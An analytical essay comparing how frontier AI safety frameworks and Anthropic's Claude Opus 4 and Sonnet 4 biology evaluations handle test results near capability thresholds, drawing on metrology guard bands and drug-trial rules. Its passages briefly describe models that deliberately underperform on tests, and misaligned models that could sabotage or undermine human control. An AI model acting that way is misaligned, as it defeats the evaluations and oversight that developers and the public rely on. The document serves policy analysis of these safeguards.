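Laboratories that check products against a legal or technical limit never know the true value exactly. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a joint guide from the international metrology bodies, describes the simplest rule, which is to accept any item that measures within the limit. When a reading is very close to the limit, the decision then has up to a 50% chance of being wrong. To reduce the chance of accepting a bad item, the laboratory moves the acceptance limit inwards by a distance called the guard band. If the guard band equals the expanded uncertainty U, which is two standard deviations of the measurement error, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

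Police move the cutoff the other way, because they want to be sure before they punish someone. In OIML's example, a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% confident that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

Some laboratories use both guard bands, which gives four verdicts. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, calls them pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The edges depend on the measurement uncertainty and the error rate that the customer will accept. A guard band of 0.83U keeps the chance of a wrong acceptance below 5%, one of 1.5U keeps it below 0.16%, and one of 3U keeps it below one in a million. The costs of error affect the edges only through the customer's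 choice of rate. With L = 100, C = 5 and no further test available, Heron's developer would accept at most a 5% chance of a missed danger, so it would want the 0.83U band on the safe side of the limit and no band on the other side.

The measurement documents give little guidance on what to do with a conditional result. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* states that it gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive test. That is reasonable for a general standard, since a doubtful kitchen scale and a doubtful pressure vessel need different treatment. ILAC does require the laboratory and customer to agree on the decision rule before measuring, because the same reading can pass under one guard band and fail under another. ILAC also holds that whoever receives the verdict takes the risk that it is wrong, because they chose the rule,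 but a frontier developer chooses the rule without taking most of the risk.

### Go, consider and no-go in drug trials

Drug companies have to decide after a small trial whether to pay for a large one. Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues (2007), in *Model-based Drug Development*, noted that fewer than 10% of the compounds entering clinical trials eventually succeed, so most of these decisions are about drugs that will fail. The three-way rule associated with their work uses two effect sizes, the one the company hopes for and the smallest that would make the drug worth developing. The company goes ahead if the trial makes it likely enough that the drug beats the smaller figure and leaves the larger one plausible. It stops if the larger figure looks implausible. Any other result is classed as "consider".

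The edges of the middle zone therefore depend on commercial and medical judgements about which effects are useful, and on the probabilities the company demands. A company that required a 90% chance of beating the smaller figure, rather than 80%, would put more drugs in the middle. For drugs in this "consider" zone, managers look at other evidence, such as side effects, rival drugs and the price of another trial. Some designs set part of this process in advance. *A flexible multi-metric Bayesian framework for decision-making in Phase II multi-arm multi-stage studies* checks each treatment for a lack of benefit, applies a decision rule to an early sign of response, and then ranks the treatments against one another.

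This is the closest of the three fields to the AI case, because a company whose result falls between the thresholds can collect more data on the same drug. But the drug stays off the market in the meantime, and only patients in the company's trials receive it. A developer that releases a model while continuing to study it has made a different decision from one that withholds the model during further study, even if both call the result inconclusive.

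### Why "indifference" is the wrong word for the middle

On Heron's first test, a score of 30 out of 50 was undecided, and the biologists would accept either verdict for true success rates between 50% and 70%. But when one kind of error is worse than the other, how the developer treats a model with that score matters a great deal.

Suppose the developer initially thought Heron's true rate was equally likely to be 50% or 70%, ignoring all other rates for simplicity. Each correct answer is 1.4 times as likely at 70% as at 50%, and each wrong answer is 0.6 times as likely. After 30 correct and 20 wrong answers, the probability that Heron is dangerous (that its true rate is 70%) is about 47%. Releasing it has an expected cost of 47, while adding safeguards costs 5, so the developer has a clear reason to prefer safeguards.

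If the better follow-up test is available, the developer should clear Heron at 25 correct answers or fewer, test further at 26 to 28, and add safeguards at 29 or more. The original cutoffs were 26 and 34, so safeguards become justified at a score well below the one that would convince a statistician that the model is dangerous. Equal error limits of 1% treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

The developer is indifferent between releasing and adding safeguards only when the probability is C/L. Elsewhere in the band it should prefer one of them, often strongly, even though it would rather test than do either.

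The biologists' indifference about true rates between 50% and 70% may also be misplaced, because harm probably rises gradually with ability. If a model at 60% would do a tenth of the harm of one at 70%, the expected loss from releasing it without safeguards would be 10, still twice the cost of the safeguards. The indifference region makes sense only around the level of ability where the harm safeguards would prevent roughly equals their cost, and that level may be lower than the one experts would call dangerous. A developer should ask the biologists how much harm a model at each level could do, as well as which levels worry them.

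### Estimating q

Chow's rule assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when those probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An engineer can tune such thresholds on thousands of labelled cases, but a frontier developer has only a handful of earlier models, most of them unlabelled.

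Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to build the estimate from smaller pieces. They criticise existing cyber thresholds for treating a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other, with no probabilities attached. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, which depends on the states of the variables that feed into it. In their example about phishing emails, the variables include how fluently the AI writes and how well email filters work, and the final variable is whether an employee opens the malicious message. New evidence about any variable changes the probabilities throughout the network. The final variable could have states such as "high" and "intolerable", and their probabilities would serve as q.

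When data are scarce, experts estimate the numbers, and the analyst treats their estimates as a small set of observations. Suppose experts put an attack's success rate at 30% and are about as confident as if they had seen 20 attempts. If 5 of 10 real attempts then succeed, the combined estimate is 11 successes in 30, or 37%. The more confident the experts are, the less new data change the result, so overconfident experts' errors can take a lot of data to correct.

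Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) take this further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, with working models of several attack scenarios. They start from the risk without AI, use benchmark results to estimate how much AI adds, and compare human experts' estimates with those of language models. Jackson and colleagues point out that such models often treat each step of an attack as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Reports from security companies, a common source of data, may also exaggerate threats that the companies' products address.

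Turning evaluation results into probabilities is the hardest step and the one a developer needs most. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for it, and their own networks are illustrations without a worked-out risk estimate. They also see no objective data for checking a network's estimate of intolerable risk. But building a network makes people state their assumptions one at a time, where others can challenge them, and for now that is probably a better reason to build one than the estimate it produces.

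### Estimating L

L is at least as uncertain as q, because it is the product of several guesses. An analyst might suppose that ten criminal groups would use the model in a year, that it raises each group's chance of success by two percentage points, and that a success does $5 billion of damage. L is then $1 billion a year. If each guess could be off by a factor of three in either direction, L could be anywhere from $37 million to $27 billion a year.

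Even a tenfold error can change the decision completely. With the same safeguards and the better test, a developer who thinks Heron has a 5% chance of being dangerous should act as follows.

| L | Band in which testing is best | Decision at q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% to 78% | Release |
| 100 | 1.7% to 26% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.17% to 3.4% | Add safeguards |

A developer who can't choose between these values should average them, weighted by likelihood, rather than take the middle one. If all three are equally likely, the average loss is 370, and the band runs from about 0.5% to 9%. The largest value accounts for most of that average, so uncertainty about L lowers both edges of the band compared with using the middle value, which makes safeguards easier to justify. Critics can fairly object that this lets anyone justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Answering them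 requires an argument about how likely the largest value is, and there is little evidence to support such arguments.

L also depends on what the model is compared with. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, adding safeguards to Heron prevents less harm. Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons with other models, because a developer that compares each new model only with existing ones may come to accept rising risk as normal. They prefer to compare a model with what people could do without AI.

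A developer may not need an exact figure for L. If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, the break-even probability is 0.5%. If they would prevent $1 billion, the break-even probability is 5%. A committee that can't say whether q is 8% or 20% can still see that q is above both break-even points. The exact inputs matter much more when the plausible ranges for q and C/L overlap.

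Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect forecasts. Jackson and colleagues call the definition of "intolerable" risk a societal question, and note that the people who control an involuntary risk are often not the people exposed to it. A company that counts only the part of L it would pay itself, through lawsuits and lost business, will calculate a higher C/L and release models that the public would want it to hold back.

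## What published frameworks say about results near a threshold

None of the frameworks compared here sets separate rule-out and rule-in thresholds with an undecided band between them. Developers handle results near a threshold in other ways, and small differences in a framework's wording can determine whether a model with inconclusive results gets stronger safeguards.

The wording also changes quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. Google released version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, the fourth version in two years. OpenAI has used the second version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025 and appears not to have published the promised rewrite by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European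 law. xAI published numeric limits in August 2025, and Shanghai AI Lab tested models against "yellow lines" and "red lines" that same year.

| Framework | Form of the threshold | Second line | Burden of proof | Response to an unclear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Descriptions of two levels, High and Critical | Preset test scores that suggest a level may have been reached | Unassigned for capability, on OpenAI for safeguards | A committee can ask for more research |
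| xAI | Maximum rates of unwanted answers | None | On xAI, to score below the limit | None specified |
| Google | Descriptions of Tracked and Critical levels | An alert threshold slightly below each Critical level | Unassigned until a model reaches a level, then on Google | Closer assessment and a response plan after an alert |
| Anthropic | Descriptions, with some figures for AI research | None | On the developer, but mainly as a recommendation to the industry | No general rule |
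| Shanghai AI Lab | Red lines for intolerable risk | Yellow lines as early warnings | Unassigned | More threat modelling and testing |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Descriptions of three tiers | A safety margin of unspecified size | Mostly on OpenAI | OpenAI has sometimes assumed that the model crossed |

### OpenAI's two levels

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI can't release a High model without adequate safeguards, and a Critical model needs them even during development. The range between the two levels is an intermediate tier.

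Testing begins with automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.

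This is much like the doctor's option of testing before deciding on treatment. But the framework doesn't specify which scores should lead to a deep dive, how long one may take, or what the group should do if the result is also inconclusive. Release presumably waits for the deep dive, since the group asks for one when it needs more evidence to make a recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't state this as a rule. OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

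OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, so a low score would be fairly weak evidence of safety. Yet the group may clear a model on automated results alone if every score is below its indicative threshold. That could still be reasonable if OpenAI sets the thresholds low enough, but the framework gives no method for choosing them.

OpenAI is more definite about models that deliberately underperform. It says a possible response is to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to use a conservative upper bound on the model's true performance. If Heron scored 40% and testers thought it could be hiding up to 30 percentage points, they would treat its score as 70%. OpenAI applies this reasoning only to deliberate underperformance, but could have extended it to other sources of doubt, such as weak prompting.

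Once the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it can recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The framework does not require comparable confidence to find that a model is below the threshold, so the stricter standard does not apply to a model that falls just short of High.

The first version, from December 2023, also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI dropped them in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. According to Constantin, OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence about Astra. Eleven days before that statement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier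 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. The 2025 framework does not include "cannot rule out" in its list of findings.

### xAI's numeric limits

xAI's 2025 framework allows release if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as true. Both limits apply to a model's behaviour with its safeguards in place. A highly capable model with good filters could meet the first one easily, so meeting it doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

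xAI gives no sample size or error rate for its limits. Suppose a tester checks the 1-in-20 limit by sending 100 restricted requests and passing any model that answers four or fewer. A model with a true answer rate of 6% would pass about 28% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% would fail about 37% of the time. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model and the chance of wrongly failing one each below 5%, the tester could pass only models that answered at most one request and fail only those that answered ten or more. Results from two to nine would be undecided.

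Chance matters less on MASK because, with 1,000 scenarios, a 5% error limit puts the cutoffs less than three percentage points from the line. The larger difficulty is justifying the line, since a model that is dishonest in 45% of the scenarios would pass comfortably.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google also describes its Critical Capability Levels in words. For example, a model reaches the cybersecurity level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google sets alert thresholds below these levels, based on test results, expert judgement and other information. The gap between an alert threshold and its level is a safety buffer against progress between assessments, and any protection against measurement error is a side effect. The framework gives no figure for the gap's size.

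After an alert, Google's experts, with outside help if needed, assess how close the model is to the critical level and how much risk it poses. They then draw up a response plan, usually made up mainly of safeguards. But if they judge the risk acceptable and the model still "distant" from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

Raising an alert threshold can be sensible, because an alert that goes off for every new model soon stops being informative. Suppose the threshold is 20 correct answers and a model called Heron scores 24, but a laboratory exercise then shows that novices do no better with Heron than without it. Raising the threshold to 28 would be reasonable, because the decision uses new evidence of a different kind. If the developer raised it only because 24 didn't seem very worrying, it would be choosing its cutoff after seeing the score. Google's framework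 permits the change on its experts' judgement and doesn't require the company to publish it. Google may also adjust alert thresholds, or test more often, when faster progress makes the buffer too small.

Google's framework has no separate rule for accepting risk when an assessment can't establish whether a model has reached a capability level. If the assessment indicates that the model has reached none, Google deems the risk acceptable. If the model has reached one, Google has to judge that the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, and for a critical level it must add a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is low enough. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, so when a result is unclear, its reviewers presumably choose the rule that seems closer.

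Early-warning tests also measure how close a model is to the lower Tracked Capability Levels, but the framework defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels. A model can therefore approach a tracked level without triggering a formal alert. This is easier to defend than the same gap at a critical level would be, because the harm at a tracked level is smaller.

For automated AI research, Google can reduce its uncertainty by looking at how much its models have already sped up its own work, as well as at test scores. Google reasons that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into this use of its models than it does. Records of this speedup have a smaller proxy gap than practice tasks, but they are available only after staff have started using the model. Developers have no comparable evidence for biological weapons.

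### The arithmetic of Anthropic's 2023 buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, quantified the buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The company aimed to set its warning thresholds at the ability expected of a model with one sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. It promised to test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold.

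The worst case is a model that falls just short of triggering the alarm. Let D be the effective compute at which the danger appears. The model passes at just under D/6, grows fourfold, and faces its next test at just under 4D/6, or 67% of D. It can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would leave about two months to finish the tests and prepare safeguards. With a 4× buffer instead of 6×, there would be no time left, and with a 3× buffer the model could exceed D by a third before its next test.

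To use such a buffer, the developer has to convert compute into a test score. A sixfold increase in compute is about 2.6 doublings. If the feared level were a 70% success rate and Heron's rate rose by 5 percentage points with each doubling, the alarm would need to be set at 57%. At 10 points per doubling it would need to be set at 44%, and at 20 points, 18%. The developer therefore needs to know how steeply scores rise just below the dangerous level, where it has no models to measure yet. Better tools could also use up the margin. If they added as much ability between tests as a doubling of compute, the total growth would be eightfold, more than the sixfold buffer allows.

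Anthropic dropped the 6× figure in October 2024. It explains in its policy's changelog that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. It replaced the figure with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

The argument against the precise number is convincing, since nobody had shown that six was right, but uncertainty about how fast scores rise is a reason for a larger buffer, unless the developer can test more often. Anthropic instead lengthened one of its testing intervals, for improvements made after a model's main training, from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter schedule led its teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. A more thorough test may well be worth the wait, but the developer then has to allow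 for more growth before the next one. If the improvements multiplied effective compute by 1.5 every three months, it would grow by a factor of 2.25 between tests six months apart.

In the same revision, Anthropic stopped requiring stronger safeguards when a model reached a set level of ability to survive and copy itself without human help, because it decided that this level didn't justify them. Reaching it instead became a "checkpoint", which led to more testing and faster preparation.

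### Who has to prove what

The 2024 version also replaced predefined tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

This put the burden of proof on developers to show that a model is safe. Heron's score of 30 out of 50 is in the undecided band, so a developer that must show Heron is safe can't clear it, while a developer that acts only on proof of danger has no reason to add safeguards. Assigning the burden of proof therefore settles whether a developer adds safeguards when a score falls in the undecided band.

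Under Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies, if the company couldn't make the required case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, then check that the model didn't also need the next level of safeguards. This is the clearest general rule for an ambiguous result among the texts compared here. But the policies attached no score to "sufficiently far", so two committees could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on whether they were cautious or eager to release the model.

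Version 3.0 removed that rule in February 2026. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about the harm their systems could cause. For the lower of its two biological and chemical thresholds, the developer should argue that using or stealing the model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Good safeguards can support that argument even if the model's ability is unclear, whereas the 2024 test required the developer to show that the model lacked the ability.

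Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It commits more firmly to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it explains the evidence, states whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and weighs the remaining risk against the benefits. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing biological and chemical protections, so a new ambiguous result needn't change anything for that lower threshold.

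The burden of proof is reversed for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Dramatic acceleration means progress at double the normal rate. If effective compute normally grew 9× in a year, it would have to grow roughly 81×, which is two years' normal growth in one. Anthropic must observe or expect such a doubling, but need only find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

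Two further promises depend on this finding. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and its public version omits important information. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it also promises to delay development until it has a strong safety argument. Neither promise automatically applies if Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, although the trustees who oversee the company can still request a review. Outside reviewers would probably be most useful when Anthropic can't tell. Anthropic revised the definition again in July 2026 and conceded that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.

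### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its development or release should stop. The yellow line is meant as an early warning, but the yellow zone also works as an intermediate tier because it has its own safeguards.

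In the lab's 2025 tests, no model crossed a red line. All the models were in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for copying themselves and strategic deception, but some reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion because they influenced people effectively.

Those placements are findings about the models. In biology and chemistry, by contrast, the lab couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models, and it said that firmer claims would require more detailed threat modelling and testing. A reader who sees "yellow" for both persuasion and biology could assume that the evidence was equally good. Results can also be unclear at either the yellow line or the red line, and a mistake at the red line would have much worse consequences. A test with the same error limits at both lines would not reflect that difference.

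### Safety margins in European law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it define measurable tiers of risk, analyse each risk, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, add safeguards and reassess. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, weaknesses in the assessment such as poor prompting, and safeguards that fail or that attackers get around.

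The Code's margin is broader than Google's buffer, which deals mainly with progress between assessments. A margin based on sampling error alone would not satisfy the Code. The Code lets developers choose the size of the margin, so two companies could both claim to comply and still clear very different models. The margin works like a guard band on the safe side of the limit. It moves the point at which a developer can clear a model, but doesn't set a second point at which the evidence would show that the model is dangerous.

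OpenAI's governance framework gives an example of the company applying such a margin. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI also notes that some of its tests can help rule out a capability but can't establish it. In the terms used here, those tests have a rule-out threshold but no rule-in threshold. For example, a model that does badly on basic laboratory questions probably can't guide a novice through a whole experiment, but doing well on them doesn't show that it can.

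The example describes what OpenAI has done and doesn't commit it to doing the same next time. OpenAI also commits more broadly to withholding a model if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but it doesn't say what it will do when its staff can't estimate that risk. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. A model with inconclusive results could therefore fall under both the older framework's request for more evidence and the newer one's safety margin, with no stated rule for which takes precedence.

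### Thresholds with doubt in the definition

Two current frameworks build uncertainty into the definition of a threshold. Google's tracked level for misalignment covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that they would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings applies when it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

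Under definitions like these, a model can meet the threshold just because it might be able to cause the final harm, so the developer doesn't need a separate rule for unclear results. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable. Anthropic recommends a safety argument that can at first be fairly simple and rest mainly on what the model can't do, with more evidence required as the risk becomes harder to rule out. In both cases the first response to doubt takes little work, which makes such a low threshold easier to accept.

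The same wording would be harder to apply to a threshold that stops development. Almost any harm is possible in principle, so a company would need to decide how small a probability counts as ruled out. With a cutoff of 1%, many models might face restrictions that would be excessive at a threshold meant for clear danger. A cutoff of 20% would allow a considerable risk to go untreated. Neither Google nor Anthropic gives a figure.

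These frameworks also set no deadline for resolving an uncertain classification. Google repeats its assessments, and Anthropic issues reports at least every six months, but neither company has to resolve the uncertainty by the next assessment or report. Anthropic's old rule had the same gap. It required the company to treat a model with unclear results as dangerous but didn't specify what later evidence would be enough to justify removing the safeguards.

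## The two-threshold biology tests of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 together. Both had produced unclear results on biology tests, but Anthropic gave them different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on how the company tested the models, gives both the scores and the cutoffs, so outsiders can check the decisions against the company's own rules.

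At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It had released every earlier model under ASL-2, which meant training models to refuse weapons requests and guarding them against opportunistic theft. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 was for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Anthropic was confident that neither Opus 4 nor Sonnet 4 was near that level, so it only had to decide whether either needed ASL-3.

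Anthropic designs rule-out evaluations to show that a model is below a capability threshold, and rule-in evaluations to show that it has crossed one. In a rule-out evaluation, Anthropic concludes that the model lacks the capability if it misses certain performance targets. A rule-in evaluation requires reliable performance on harder tasks and usually involves a trial with human participants, so it is slower and more complex to run. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations, but two of its biology tests had both a rule-out and a rule-in cutoff.

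### The uplift trial

In the first of these tests, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic measured uplift by dividing the average score of a group that had a model by the average score of the control group. Its threat analysis had found that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that one of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. The Opus 4 group averaged 63% ± 13%, a reported uplift of 2.53×, and the Sonnet 4 group averaged 42% ± 11%, a reported uplift of 1.70×. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53× under the same grading scheme. Every participant's plan contained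 critical failures.

Both models were below the lower cutoff, so the trial cleared them by the published numbers. Anthropic accepted that result for Sonnet 4, but judged Opus 4 too close to the cutoff to rule out that it had reached the ASL-3 threshold.

Sampling error alone would justify this caution. Anthropic doesn't state whether ±13% is a standard deviation or a 95% interval. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8× to 3.6×. If it is a 95% interval for the average score, the range is about 1.4× to 4.4×. Both ranges include 2.8× and exclude 5×. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because Anthropic divides by its low score. If the controls had averaged 20%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15×, and at 30% it would have been 2.1×.

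Anthropic could have used a guard band, as measurement laboratories do. If it had accepted at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true uplift was 2.8×, it would have cleared only models with a measured uplift of about 2.1× or less if ±13% is a standard deviation, or about 1.8× or less if it is a 95% interval. Sonnet 4 would have passed in both cases and Opus 4 would have failed in both. Anthropic's informal judgement matched the result of this explicit error limit, but nobody could have predicted that judgement from the published cutoff of 2.8×.

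The upper cutoff, an uplift of 5×, may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If scores couldn't exceed 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4×, and the trial could not have ruled the capability in, however able the model was. Anthropic gave an alternative upper cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it might mean the gain as a share of the assisted group's score, in which case 0.8 is the same as an uplift of 5×. If it means the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%. On either definition, a model could have reached the upper cutoff only if the control group had scored 20% or less.

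Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also requires practical skill, materials and persistence. It still used a similar cutoff for the written trial to be conservative, presumably because a model is likely to help more on paper than in practice.

### Best-of-five scores on the virology tasks

The other test with two cutoffs consisted of two long virology tasks, which the model worked through alone, using software tools. A score below 50% ruled out the ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything else put the model in "a middle zone requiring additional evaluation". Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the rule-in threshold, and 0.720 on the second, in the middle zone. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle zone.

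None of these is an average score. Anthropic labels the results of the second task "pass@5", which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of single attempts, and the attempts are independent and equally hard, then

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

A fairly low success rate is therefore enough to reach either cutoff.

| | Score with five attempts | Implied success rate per attempt |
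|---|---|---|
| Rule-out threshold | 50% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 18% |
| Opus 4 | 72% | 22% |
| Rule-in threshold | 80% | 28% |

The implied success rates per attempt are minimums. If some parts of the task were easy for the model and others nearly impossible, extra attempts would add little, and the true rate could be much closer to the reported score.

The first task's label, "max of 5", suggests that Anthropic gave partial credit and kept the best of five scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 points, Opus 4's 83% would correspond to an average of about 71%, in the middle zone if the cutoffs applied to averages. For the second task, Anthropic also reported the highest results it found across several versions of each model, which would raise the scores further.

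Best-of-five scoring is a cautious way to rule a capability out, since a model that stays below 50% even with five attempts is probably weak. It is less suitable for ruling a capability in, because Anthropic's definition of a rule-in evaluation requires consistent, reliable performance, and a model that fails on almost three quarters of its attempts could still reach 80%. Anthropic doesn't state whether it chose the cutoffs with five attempts in mind.

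On a separate creative biology test, Anthropic preferred to use Opus 4's average score rather than its best attempts, because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question would have raised the score from 0.45 to 0.81. A novice with five attempts at a virology task would have much the same difficulty telling which was correct.

### Different safeguards for two uncertain models

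Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. These were the main results behind the decisions, but Anthropic also used other evidence.

| | Anthropic's cutoffs | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
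| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three sets | Close to human level |
| Three days of expert probing | None | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
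| Safeguards | | ASL-3 | ASL-2 |

Anthropic published no rule for combining these results, and different rules would have led to different safeguards. If a model had to be ruled out on every test to avoid ASL-3, both models would have needed the stricter safeguards. If the uplift trial had decided the matter alone, because it was the test most like real misuse, neither would have. A rule that required ASL-3 only when some test ruled the capability in would have matched the actual outcome, with ASL-3 only for Opus 4, because Opus 4 scored above 80% on one virology task.

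Anthropic didn't justify the outcome that way, though. Its reason for Opus 4 was that it could not rule the threshold out. For Sonnet 4's virology scores, it reassured readers that the model remained below the rule-in threshold. This put the burden of proof on showing safety for Opus 4 but on showing danger for Sonnet 4.

Requiring a clean result on every test would not have been practical either. Even Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 a few months earlier, beat the experts' average on the virology questions with images, so that test could no longer clear any new model. Anthropic had to judge which tests still counted, but it could have published that judgement alongside the cutoffs.

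### The activation of ASL-3

The test scores probably had little influence on Opus 4's safeguards at launch. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next most capable model under ASL-3 even if it hadn't established that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed, and it expected to improve them through use. The evaluations then gave it further reasons, because Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some tests and several outside experts reported that the new model was qualitatively different from any they had tried.

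The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to use moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate requests. It offered rewards to people who found ways around them and allowed exemptions for vetted organisations. To protect the model from theft, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

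The rule then in force required ASL-3 for Opus 4, because Anthropic had not found the model to be "sufficiently far" below the threshold. In its announcement, however, Anthropic described applying ASL-3 as something its policy allowed even when it was not sure a model needed the higher standard.

Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

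### Did Sonnet 4 get the additional evaluation?

The tests mattered more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic had not committed in advance to protecting it under ASL-3. It had two scores in the middle zone, so it required additional evaluation. It went through an uplift trial and expert probing, and the results of both supported clearing it. Its uplift was only slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7's, and Deloitte's experts found that it performed similarly to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4.

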